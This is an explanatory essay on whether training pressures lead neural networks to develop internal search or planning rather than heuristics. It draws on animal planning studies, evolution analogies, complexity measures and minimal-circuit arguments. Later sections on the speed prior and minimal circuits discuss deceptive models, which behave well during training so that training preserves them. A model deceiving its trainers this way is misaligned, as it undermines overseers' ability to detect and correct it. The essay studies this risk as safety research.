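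Another test shows why the network did not simulate more routes. After it had found the goal once, the researchers forced it to simulate a set number of routes before it set off again. Each extra simulation shortened the return trip on average, up to at least 15 simulations. But 15 simulations take 1.8 seconds, long enough to walk four steps, so extra simulations could improve the route and still take more time than they saved. Hiding the simulated routes from the network removed most of the improvement, so the network was using their content and not just benefiting from extra processing.

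Smaller networks often simulated more than larger ones, and networks of every size simulated less as training went on. Planning can apparently make up for limited capacity or experience. Jensen and colleagues think lack of experience is a major reason animals plan. Their network trained on 8 million episodes, whereas people did well after reading the instructions.

The researchers also reanalysed brain recordings from three rats in a similar maze. While a rat stands still, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in the order they would if it were running along a path. When such a sequence led to the goal, the rat's next move matched the sequence's first step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for other sequences. This would be expected if rats use the sequences to plan, but a rat that had already chosen its route might produce the same result.

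Jensen and colleagues' network could choose only whether to simulate another route. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar network that also learned which pieces of information to request from a separate module. Each request reduced its reward. In one task, people and the network had to find a valuable path through a branching diagram. People could see the points at each place only while looking directly at it, so their eye movements showed what they were considering.

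People and the network both tended to examine next the branch that looked most promising so far, as in best-first search, a standard method. The network did this more strongly when the penalty for each request was larger. Both also returned to places near the start, as if they had forgotten what they had found there. People went back a step more often than the network did. Some of this behaviour was just information gathering, since people had to look at the points to learn them.

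The researchers had made planning easier to learn in two ways. In the branching task, they forced the network to search forwards by letting it examine a place only after it had examined the one leading to it. In another task, the network had to accept or reject offers by following a chain of objects. The researchers did not tell it the rules of each offer directly, because it might then have memorised the answer to each set of rules. It learned to examine the next object in the chain 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore show that a network can learn to plan efficiently when it has a suitable tool and no easy shortcut. With a shortcut available, the same penalty on thinking might have led it to a heuristic.

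### Games that do not wait

In Jensen and colleagues' maze, the clock ran while the network thought, but nothing else moved. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) used games that continue while the player thinks. In Pac-Man the ghosts keep moving, in Tetris the pieces keep falling, and in Snake the snake keeps going. A planner like AlphaZero could search for one to four frames, with 32 simulations in each. A quick network without search chose the moves in any earlier frames, and the planner chose the move in the last one. The paper also used Hex and Go, in which the board stays still but thinking uses up the player's clock.

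The researchers then trained a small network, the gate, to choose how long the planner should search. Its inputs are the game and the planner's assessment of it. The gate runs once and takes far less time than a search, so choosing how long to plan adds little delay. The researchers added no penalty for search time, so the gate learned the consequences of slow decisions only from the results of the games.

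| Game | Best fixed planning time | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex (expected score, 0.5 is even) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score, 0.5 is even) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate beat every fixed planning time in all five games. In the first three, the planner averaged 32 simulations per frame regardless of the gate's output, so the improvement came from better timing, not more computation.

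Danger had opposite effects in different games. In Pac-Man, the gate chose short searches when a ghost was close and long ones when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it chose short searches on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement will do, and longer ones on crowded boards. In Snake, it searched longer when the snake had little room. A crowded board and a nearby ghost both make mistakes more serious, but the ghost also leaves less time to avoid them. The researchers say the gate plans most when the state is dangerous or constrained, which fits Tetris and Snake better than Pac-Man.

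When the researchers ran the three moving games on one processor and the planner on another, so that the game actually continued during the search, the scores stayed close to those in the simulation. But the planner still had a perfect simulator of each game, and the researchers had fixed the planner's abilities before training the gate.

The gate also could not skip search entirely. Its shortest option was 32 simulations in the moving games, 16 in Go and 2 in Hex. The main results therefore compare more planning with less, rather than planning with habit. A version of Hex in which a player who runs out of time loses immediately offers a more direct comparison. In that version, the gate had an expected score of 0.95 against the quick network playing without search.

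Planning can also use up time that a system needs for learning. Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020), in *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, trained a program like AlphaZero on three control tasks, with a fixed total computing time for each. It did best with 8 simulations per move when balancing a pole, and with 32 when driving a car up a hill or towards a target. In the target task, it completed 750 practice runs with 16 simulations per move, 332 with 32 and only 93 with 128. More planning therefore gave it better examples to learn from, but fewer of them. The researchers repeated each experiment only three times, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the best amount of planning was in the middle of the range in all three tasks.

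### Where planning survives a time cost

When planning took time, the agents in these studies more often planned selectively than stopped planning altogether. The clearest example of an agent that stopped is Keramati and colleagues' simulated rat, which faced the same lever hundreds of times. Jensen and colleagues' network still simulated routes after training. Its training episodes covered only about 3% of the possible mazes, so it usually faced a maze for which it hadn't already learned a route.

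Looking ahead helps when there are several promising futures and the best choice depends on which one happens. Novelty alone is not enough. In open water, the predator's starting place varied between chases, but the same few routes kept working. The animal must also predict those futures well enough to choose between them, which the short-sighted prey could not do. Finally, the search must finish in time to act, which is why the gate cut searches short when a ghost was near. If any of these conditions fails, the value of computation is likely to be negative.

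The evidence is weakest on how accurate predictions must be for looking ahead to beat habit. Mugan and MacIver's prey had an accurate model of the predator, and Muppidi and colleagues' planner had a perfect copy of the game. Neither study gradually made the model worse to find out when habit becomes the better choice.

In all of the artificial systems, the researchers also supplied the means of planning, and training or a fixed rule only determined how to use it. Penalizing such a system for the time it takes can teach it when to search. The same penalty wouldn't necessarily lead a network to develop search, although some game-playing networks have developed it without being given a planner.

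## Which costs a training run puts on a network

Natural selection acts on all the resources an animal uses, because food used by brain tissue and seconds lost to deliberation can both reduce its number of offspring. A reader's comment on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* gives the example of a dragonfly. A brain that could reason about reproduction would need more space and energy than a dragonfly's way of life allows, so the insect is fitter without one.

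The training loss normally depends only on how wrong the network's outputs are. A cost therefore changes what the network learns only if it makes the outputs worse or someone adds it to the loss. The developers pay any other costs, such as hardware and electricity.

### Idle parameters

Developers choose the number of parameters before training begins. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and would take up the same space even if half of them were useless.

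An animal whose brain shrinks has more energy for other things, such as producing eggs. Removing parameters brings no comparable benefit in gradient descent. Setting a billion unneeded parameters to zero leaves the loss unchanged, and ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. A network can therefore keep a large stock of heuristics, or a planner it rarely uses, without penalty until it runs short of capacity.

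### The same work for every input

In a *dense* network, every forward pass uses every parameter, so each pass takes the same amount of computation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* with two computers running networks of the same design, one predicting English words and the other predicting the pixels of images. The two processors carry out almost the same sequence of instructions on different numbers. Two ordinary programs, such as one that sorts a list and one that analyses sound frequencies, would require very different sequences of instructions.

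Llama 3.1 405B performs about 810 billion arithmetic operations per token, roughly two per parameter, whether it is comparing four plans or recalling a phrase. Search within a forward pass therefore requires no extra computation. Similarly, a demanding task raises the energy use of a mammal's brain by only about 5%.

Search takes up computation that a network could use for something else. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that Llama can do at most about 500 serial steps per token, because it has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must follow one another. A network uses up layers if it evaluates options one after another, and width (how many numbers each layer can process at once) if it evaluates them side by side.

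If simulating and judging one chess move took three layers, Ruoss and colleagues' 16-layer chess network could examine five moves in sequence, with one layer left for everything else. Examining all of the roughly 30 legal moves in parallel would take only three layers, but each layer would need room for about 30 sets of intermediate results, or about 900 to look one move further ahead.

The operations available to a network may make search take up even more room. A network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Byrnes expects that a network imitating a computer's memory or a sorting routine this way would run far more slowly than ordinary code. Byrnes is arguing against the idea that an automated process will discover the best learning algorithms, but the argument also applies to planning, because a planner has to store options and compare their scores.

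The same search displaces a smaller share of a larger network's other computation. Four layers of lookahead are a quarter of a 16-layer network but only about 3% of a 126-layer one. Training should produce search if using those four layers for lookahead reduces the loss more than using them for pattern recognition would. A larger network also has room for more heuristics, so we can't tell from size alone whether it will learn search or heuristics.

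### Partial exceptions

Many recent language models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 4 for each token, most of its parameters are idle for any one token, much as most of the cortex is quiet at any moment. A rarely used skill then takes up memory but adds no computation for tokens that don't use it.

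Mixture-of-experts networks usually use a fixed number of experts per token, so a difficult token gets no more computation than an easy one. Developers also often penalise uneven use of the experts, to keep all the hardware busy. This penalty could make the network less likely to reserve an expert for rare planning problems.

*Adaptive-depth* models come closer to having a running cost. They can stop after an early layer, or repeat a block of layers until they have an answer. Training does not favor stopping early unless developers add a penalty to the loss for each layer used. If the penalty is 0.01 per layer, ten layers of search lower the total loss only if they reduce the rest of it by more than 0.1. Keramati and colleagues' simulated rat weighed a better choice against lost time in the same way.

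### Penalties that developers add

The most common addition to the loss is *weight decay*, a penalty on the squares of the network's parameters, which are also called weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ / 2) × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The w terms are the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each training step, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fraction η × λ, where η is the step size. If η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1, the fraction is one in 100,000. After 100,000 steps, weights that never helped reduce the prediction loss have shrunk to about 37% of their original size.

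Weight decay is the closest thing in training to the upkeep of brain tissue. It continually shrinks a network's weights, so a circuit lasts only if it keeps improving predictions enough to offset the shrinkage. Heuristics for very rare situations may fade, as may a planner that is seldom useful.

Brain tissue uses energy in proportion to its mass, but weight decay penalises the squares of a network's weights, not simply the number it uses. Two weights of 1 can have the same effect as one weight of 2, and their squares add up to 2 instead of 4. The penalty therefore favours spreading a computation over many small weights, without reducing the amount of computing. Penalising the absolute size of the weights instead drives many of them to exactly zero, which is more like a penalty on each weight the network uses. Both are forms of *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting its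 training examples too closely.

The computation needed to run a model becomes important when the model controls how many forward passes it makes, as when it writes a chain of thought. Developers can then include a length penalty in *reinforcement learning*, which is training by reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. Another 2,000 tokens subtract 0.2 points, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. Without a penalty, the only constraint on length is any limit the developers set.

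Training usually doesn't penalize a network for being slow. A model learning to predict text can't miss the next word by taking too long, and a simulated opponent normally waits for the network to move, as the predator did in Mugan and MacIver's simulations. Time matters only if developers build it into the task, as Jensen and colleagues did in their maze and Muppidi and colleagues did in their games.

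### Selection by developers

Developers pay for the size of a model both when they train it and when people use it. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations over a dense model's lifetime is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in training and T is the number of tokens the model later reads and writes for users. The two terms are equal when T is three times D. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so serving the model takes more computation than training it did once T passes about 45 trillion. Halving N would halve both terms, which gives developers a strong reason to look for a smaller model that works as well.

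Developers carry out a second, slower selection process over architectures when they keep only the designs that give good results for their price. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by Gwern, describes many systems with two such levels. A fast learner makes detailed decisions and may be misguided, while a slow outer process such as death or bankruptcy corrects it. The outer process is reliable but gets very little information from each case. A bankruptcy after billions of decisions provides one bit of feedback, which doesn't show which decisions were at fault.

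Gwern argues that although companies vary and undergo selection, they don't evolve much because they can't copy themselves. People can copy software exactly and then change it slightly. Selection should therefore improve network architectures more easily than it improves the companies that build them.

Developers still have few trials in which to compare designs. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that they get more from one large training run than from splitting the same computing power among millions of small ones with slightly different designs. OpenAI reported that it could not tune GPT-4 extensively at full size, so it predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Developers can use smaller models to choose a large model's depth or number of experts, but they can't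 select its internal circuits one by one.

Developers' choices don't consistently favour heuristics either. Pressure to keep serving costs low favours amortisation, as in the chess network that replaced an engine's search with quick evaluations. But if customers will pay to have hard problems solved, developers also have a reason to sell models that think for longer.

### A genome too small to describe a brain

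Evolution and training differ most in how much information they can specify. The human genome has about 3 billion chemical letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so stores 2 bits, which limits the genome to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares this with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need

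10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome described nothing but the brain. The genome of *C. elegans*, a small worm, can hold about 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 58,000 needed to list the 7,000 or so connections among its 302 neurons.

Artificial networks have much more room than a genome. With 16 bits for each parameter, the comparison is:

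| | Storage in bits |
|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess network (270 million parameters) | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 × 10¹² |
| List of the human brain's connections | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

A network that only evaluates chess moves has almost three-quarters of the storage capacity of the human genome, and Llama has about 1,000 times the genome's capacity. These figures are limits on storage, not measures of knowledge. Byrnes added a correction on this point, because 100 trillion synapses in a regular grid would store no information.

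Evolution has had plenty of data. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground for Theories of Innate Knowledge*, Grimmer imagines an unbroken line of parents and children over 100,000 years. At 20,000 words a day, they would have heard about 730 billion words, compared with the 300 billion tokens used to train the language model GPT-3. But each generation could inherit genetically only what fitted in the genome.

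Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome has to contain rules for growing a brain because it has no room for a complete wiring diagram. Some of these rules produce specific behaviour. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Other rules produce mechanisms for learning. Young rats start to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to learn such maps is inborn.

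A genome could not hold a list of the best routes through every possible landscape, but it might hold a procedure for learning a map and trying out routes on it. Where instincts are not enough, the bottleneck favours compact machinery for learning and planning over a huge stock of specific responses. Zador also notes that our genome could have evolved to be larger, since one lungfish's is more than 40 times its size. A small genome may be useful, because it prevents evolution from fitting a brain too closely to past conditions.

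### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a large network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce the large network's connections. The small network received the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They then started the large network from these strengths, trained it again and repeated the process.

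A network for recognising handwritten digits had about 600,000 parameters and scored 98% after ordinary training. Rebuilt from a genomic network 322 times smaller, it scored 94% without further training. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all of its ability when compressed about 3,500-fold.

Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah moved. Without it, the cheetah often learned to tumble along or slide on its back. After 4.9-fold compression it ran normally, and it adapted faster when gravity increased by half.

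These results support the claim that a bottleneck favours simple solutions, some of which transfer well to new conditions, but they don't show that a bottleneck favours search. Heuristics can also be compact. The BeamRider network estimates the value of each move directly from the screen, and it still worked after extreme compression. Compression also didn't make learning faster in an image-recognition test, where the rebuilt networks started with higher scores but then improved at the same rate as the others.

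Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found almost the reverse. They selected networks by how well they performed after some training, but the next generation inherited only its parents' starting weights, with small random changes. On a task of matching items to their attributes, an unevolved network needed 1,597 rounds of training, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. The evolved networks still could not do the task before training, so selection had improved their ability to learn it.

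The journal eLife called the evidence incomplete. The figure of 148 was also the same in every repeat, so it may come from a single evolved starting point.

The difference in inheritance probably explains much of the contrast. Shuvaev and colleagues' genomic network passes on a compressed version of what the large network has learned, whereas Midler and Vazquez discard what was learned, as happens at death. Midler and Vazquez used no bottleneck, so selecting learners by their final performance can favour the ability to learn even when storage is plentiful.

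### Objections to comparing training with evolution

Byrnes proposes a different way to match the parts of the comparison:

| Humans | Artificial networks |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that trains and runs the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

On this view, evolution corresponds to the engineers. It shaped the brain's learning rules and reward system, and each person's experience then shaped the brain that produces behaviour. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce behaviour. If so, the evolution of brains that can learn and plan is poor evidence that gradient descent will build a second learner or planner inside a network.

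Byrnes also has doubts because of how much a network can store. The more a system knows when it starts a task, the less it gains from working things out during the task. The genome's small size forced evolution to rely on learning, but gradient descent can store facts and responses in the weights. This suggests that training is under less pressure than evolution to develop internal search.

Pope objects that evolution works on two levels, learning within a lifetime and genetic change between generations. If a brain makes two small changes a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Death then erases the results, apart from what culture preserves, and evolution makes one small adjustment to the genes. No developer would train a network for billions of steps and then delete it to make one change to the next network. Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence about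 whether AI systems will suddenly become far more capable or adopt goals that their developers did not intend.

### Replies from defenders of the analogy

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this conclusion goes too far. We can understand why something happened in one case and still treat that case as evidence about others. Otherwise, we would have to give up most comparisons with the past. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimistic character says that human evolution is the only example we have of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. That is a reason to take the example seriously, but a single case can't show how often such a process produces a planner.

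The analogy between training and evolution also has a mathematical defence. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman notes that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. On this view, training corresponds to evolution, and what a language model picks up from its prompt corresponds to learning.

Grimmer derives a similar result, in which a line of descendants climbs towards higher fitness by something like noisy gradient ascent. But evolution changes a brain's starting state and its learning rule, which is the distinction Byrnes relies on. The mathematics shows that evolution and training can make improvements in a similar way, though they may be improving different kinds of things.

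*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* for gradient descent suggests comparing training for a particular task with selective breeding, because someone chooses the goal in both cases. The comparison also fits because a breeder can protect animals from burdens they would face in the wild, as Liefting and colleagues did by feeding their wasps. Developers protect a network from the burden of its own size in much the same way.

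Some defenders accept that training should produce a different kind of mind. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. It offers a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B is mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns, with some deeper structures. It adds that newer models already seemed less shallow by August 2025.

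Training models to reason makes the comparison with evolution somewhat closer, because a model may write thousands of tokens, building on its earlier steps, before a single reward changes its weights. But those weights then carry over to the next problem without having to be compressed into a genome. The analogy is good evidence that selection by results can produce a planner, but the differences in cost make it a poor guide to how often training will do so.

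| Cost | Price in evolution | Price in training | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity cost | Energy for brain tissue, even when idle | None for idle parameters, apart from weight decay; developers pay for size | Smaller brains and models; no clear preference between search and heuristics |
| Running cost | Small for thought in mammals, larger for forming memories | None within a dense forward pass; a charge per layer or token if developers add one | Against long deliberation, where there is a charge |
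| Time cost | Lost meals and danger from predators | None unless the task runs a clock | Towards heuristics when a clock is running |
| Opportunity cost | Few neurons can signal strongly at once | Search takes up layers and width | Towards heuristics, but less so in large networks |
| Description length | A human genome holds at most 6 billion bits | Weak pressure from regularisation; large models hold trillions of bits | Towards compact machinery, strongly in evolution and weakly in training |

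## Why short programs favour search and compute limits oppose it

A procedure for finding good actions can be much shorter than a list of good actions, but it takes longer to run. Training is therefore more likely to produce search if it favours short programs than if it favours programs that do little computing. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could favour search, but they accepted part of the opposing argument.

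### Why varied tasks might produce a searcher

A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules, so it doesn't need search. Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with chess and Go, where the best programs of the time used a search routine written by programmers. A heuristic has to work in every situation the network may encounter, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. Search can also respond to a new situation immediately, but training can improve a heuristic only after it has failed.

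Their model of this trade-off measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Picking the best of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits, for example. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to its length. It uses f(x) of them to build a searcher that contributes x bits of its own in each situation. The rest go into tuning the network's responses, spread over N situations that each need a different policy. Training then favours the x that maximises

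(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training supplies 100,000 bits, and each bit of search takes 1,000 of them to build:

| Number of situations (N) | Tuning per situation without search | Tuning lost for one bit of search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 10 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 0.1 bits |

One bit of search always adds one bit in each situation, so in this example it is worth building only if there are more than 1,000 situations.

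Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and N is its weakest part. In chess, a rule such as "don't put your queen where a pawn can take it" works in a large share of positions. If each heuristic covers many situations, N is far smaller than the number of situations. The model also treats a bit of search as equal to a bit of tuning. This holds only if the network can predict the results of its actions, which Mugan and MacIver's short-sighted prey could not do.

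The same paper gives a reason to expect heuristics. Developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it usually makes sense to do most of the optimisation in training and leave the network with "highly-tuned heuristics". Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 45 trillion times as many operations as processing one token, by the rule of thumb for dense models. In the formula, a longer training run does not by itself make search less worthwhile, because P doesn't affect what one more bit of search adds or takes away. Keeping inference computation low does matter, because it limits how large x can be.

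Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it produces, because the network doesn't have to store each response. For example, if the only route through a maze has 100,000 left or right turns, listing the turns takes 100,000 bits, but a general path-finding program may take far fewer. Training that strongly favoured short programs might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it had only seen one. Compression doesn't help a network that has to learn random labels, because random labels have no shorter description.

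### One task under three rules

A program that must choose among four actions in each of a million situations could store the best action for each situation in a table. At 2 bits per entry, the table would take 2 million bits. The program could instead simulate every sequence of 10 actions and take the first action of the best one. This search program might need only 10,000 bits, including its model of the world, but it would have to evaluate 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences before each action.

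*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, however long it takes to run. By description length alone, the search program is better, because the table is 200 times as long. The table would be shorter only if there were fewer than 5,000 situations.

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that also takes account of time:

Levin complexity = length in bits + log₂(running time)

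Since log₂(1,048,576) = 20, the million evaluations add only 20 bits. Searching 20 actions ahead instead of 10 would take a million times as long and add 20 more bits. Levin's measure therefore still strongly favours search in this example.

If a hard cap limits the program to 100,000 evaluations per action, it can't run this search, and its short length no longer helps. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a version of Kolmogorov complexity that considers only programs that finish within set limits on steps and memory. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly uses a time limit to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data.

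| Rule | Table | Search program | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 2,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Search |
| Levin complexity | About 2,000,000 bits | 10,020 bits | Search |
| Cap of 100,000 evaluations | Allowed | Not allowed | Table |

A forward pass most resembles the third rule, since it has a fixed limit and no penalty below it.

### When the amount of computation is fixed

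In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) used this limit to argue against the compression argument. Programmers like short programs because their own time is usually more valuable than the computer's, and they often write an explicit search because it is the shortest solution. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size computation towards the best approximate answer that computation can give. Vendrov argues that search would take up computation and memory that the network could use to run a better policy directly.

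Vendrov considers a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The search over a million sequences of 10 actions would barely fit within these limits. The network could perform about 4,800 operations per sequence, which might be enough. But if it processed all the sequences at once, it would have less than one bit of memory for each. If it processed them in 50 batches, it would have about 5 bytes for each, but only one serial step to simulate all 10 actions.

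Vendrov accepts that search may still develop where heuristics work badly. A random maze has few regularities to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and a preference for simplicity could then be enough for search to develop. Vendrov also treats evolution as a different case, because the genomic bottleneck puts much more pressure on description length than training does. The argument applies only to search, so gradient descent might still produce thermostat-like systems that pursue goals without searching.

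### Searching without trying everything

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that critics of learned search were imagining an unnecessarily wasteful kind. He gave the example of planning a trip to the grocery store. If the shopper is busy and there are many stores, it makes sense to find a free hour first and then choose a store near wherever the shopper will be. A shopper buying frozen food must also go straight home afterwards. Each decision rules out many plans, so the shopper never has to list complete plans and compare them.

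A searcher can also generate its own heuristics by solving an easier version of a problem. If a maze had no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line to the exit. The length of that line helps the searcher decide which corridors to try first in the real maze. Wentworth notes that such heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so they remain useful when the goal changes.

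A search procedure that accepts many different goals can also call itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and then for one from Sacramento to Seattle. Dividing a problem this way can greatly reduce the computation needed. In the example with four actions, two five-action searches take a total of 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 evaluations. Even if the program tried 20 possible halfway points, it would need only 40,960, well under the cap of 100,000. But it would need to know something about which halfway points were worth trying.

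In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov called such heuristics a strong argument and wrote that the essay had substantially raised Vendrov's estimate of the probability of learned search. Vendrov thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks that can run the same layers repeatedly. A standard *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, has different parameters in each layer, so it can't simply call the same search routine again within a forward pass.

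Vendrov and Wentworth also defined search differently. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates, while Wentworth meant one that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan. Some methods solve a broad class of problems without comparing candidates. Gauss-Jordan elimination, for instance, calculates the solution to a set of linear equations directly. Wentworth's argument is therefore a good reason to expect capable networks to plan flexibly, but a weaker reason to expect them to compare many plans.

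Vendrov maintained the objection to compression, arguing that gradient descent with weight decay finds networks with small weights, which need not correspond to short programs. When another commenter suggested that small weights and short programs might be nearly equivalent, Vendrov replied that this would be a crux.

### Would the fastest circuit contain a search?

Some safety researchers have hoped to prevent dangerous kinds of search by favouring fast programs. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes this preference, called a *speed prior*, as a possible defence against deceptive models, which behave well in training so that training will preserve them. Such a model has to work out whether it is still in training, and a strong enough penalty on running time might eliminate that extra computation.

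The term "speed prior" has more than one meaning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version gives less weight to long or slow programs, much as Levin's measure does. Safety researchers often use the term to mean a preference for speed alone. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also distinguishes a preference for programs that run in few steps from a preference for small or shallow circuits.

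A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) connected without loops, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the minimal circuit nor the shallowest circuit for a task can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is that a circuit with no wasted gates would contain the result of a search rather than the search itself.

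In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that minimal circuits could still be dangerous. The argument uses *meta-learning*, in which a system learns how to learn. Suppose each task is to label a new image, given some labelled ones. If there are enough such tasks, the smallest circuit that solves them may be one that trains a model on the labelled images and then runs it. Although the circuit is minimal, the model it finds need not be the fastest possible, so that model could be deceptive.

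Hubinger showed that a set of such tasks can be combined into one, so the same problem can arise for the minimal circuit of a single task. But the proof assumes that the smallest circuit for the original tasks searches for a model and finds a deceptive one at least once. It shows what would follow if a minimal circuit contained learned search, but it doesn't show that minimal circuits do contain it.

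A commenter objected to this assumption, arguing that if speed is all that matters, a circuit should store the answers directly, or use nested rules to identify the task and then apply a ready-made policy. Hubinger answered that a circuit also has to contain all the gates for its table, and that the table grows with every new task while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm must eventually need fewer gates. The commenter agreed that learning would beat a pure table in that case, but still expected good heuristics to beat search.

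Rough numbers for the four-action example show how large "enough" can be. Suppose the table needs about one gate per stored bit, and simulating and scoring one sequence takes 1,000 gates. Because the circuit has no loops, it needs separate gates for each of the million sequences:

Search: 1,048,576 × 1,000 ≈ 1 billion gates

Table: 2 × 1,000,000 = 2 million gates

The search and heuristic circuits would be equally large at about 500 million situations. Search has the shorter description above 5,000 situations, so counting gates instead of bits raises the threshold about 100,000-fold. A more efficient search would lower it, and heuristics that each cover many situations would raise it.

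However, gradient descent works with a fixed amount of time and memory, as Vendrov pointed out, so it doesn't select between circuits of different sizes. The results on minimal circuits therefore apply to training only if gradient descent has some other bias that resembles a bias toward small circuits.

### Small weights and short programs

Two recent mathematical results suggest that a preference for small weights can resemble a preference for either small circuits or short programs, depending on the kind of network.

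In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) proved that keeping a certain measure of a residual network's parameters small is nearly equivalent to finding a small circuit. In a residual network, each layer adds something to the previous layer's result. Finding a small circuit differs most from finding the shortest program when the program's running time is much greater than its length, as with the search program in the example, which has 10,000 bits and makes a million evaluations.

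The result doesn't rule out search, though. It guarantees only that the circuit will be no larger than the square of the smallest size. The square of 2 million is 4 trillion, so a search with a billion gates would be within the limit. Weight decay also penalises a different measure from Jacot's, and no one has yet proved that gradient descent minimises Jacot's measure.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered looped networks, which apply the same layers as many times as they need and have unlimited memory. Their weights come in multiples of a fixed amount δ. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), Musat proved that the smallest possible total of the weights, each raised to a power p of at least 1, approaches

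δᵖ × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. With p = 2, this total is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. Measured in units of δᵖ, the formula gives about 750 for the 10,000-bit search program and about 96,000 for the 2-million-bit table. These numbers are only illustrative, because the result is exact only in the limit, but they show that the penalty would strongly favour search. Running the loop a million times adds nothing to it.

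This is close to the equivalence that Vendrov called a crux, so it substantially strengthens the compression argument for looped networks. It strengthens the argument much less for an ordinary forward pass, which can't repeat its layers. Musat proved the result only for the best possible network and did not examine whether training would find that network.

### What networks learn first

Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can miss a good solution that is useless until it is nearly complete. Hubinger and colleagues called this problem *reachability*. A planner has to represent options, predict their results and compare them, and it may not improve the network's outputs until it can do all three at least roughly.

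Parity is an example of a function that is short to describe but can be hard to learn. A network is given a string of random ones and zeros and has to report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The rule can be described by listing those positions. But a network that has found nine of ten relevant positions still does no better than chance, because the tenth can always reverse the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent work in which transformers were so strongly biased toward simple functions of this general kind that researchers could construct noisy data sets the transformers failed to learn from. Networks can learn parity under some conditions, such as when the ones and zeros are not evenly distributed.

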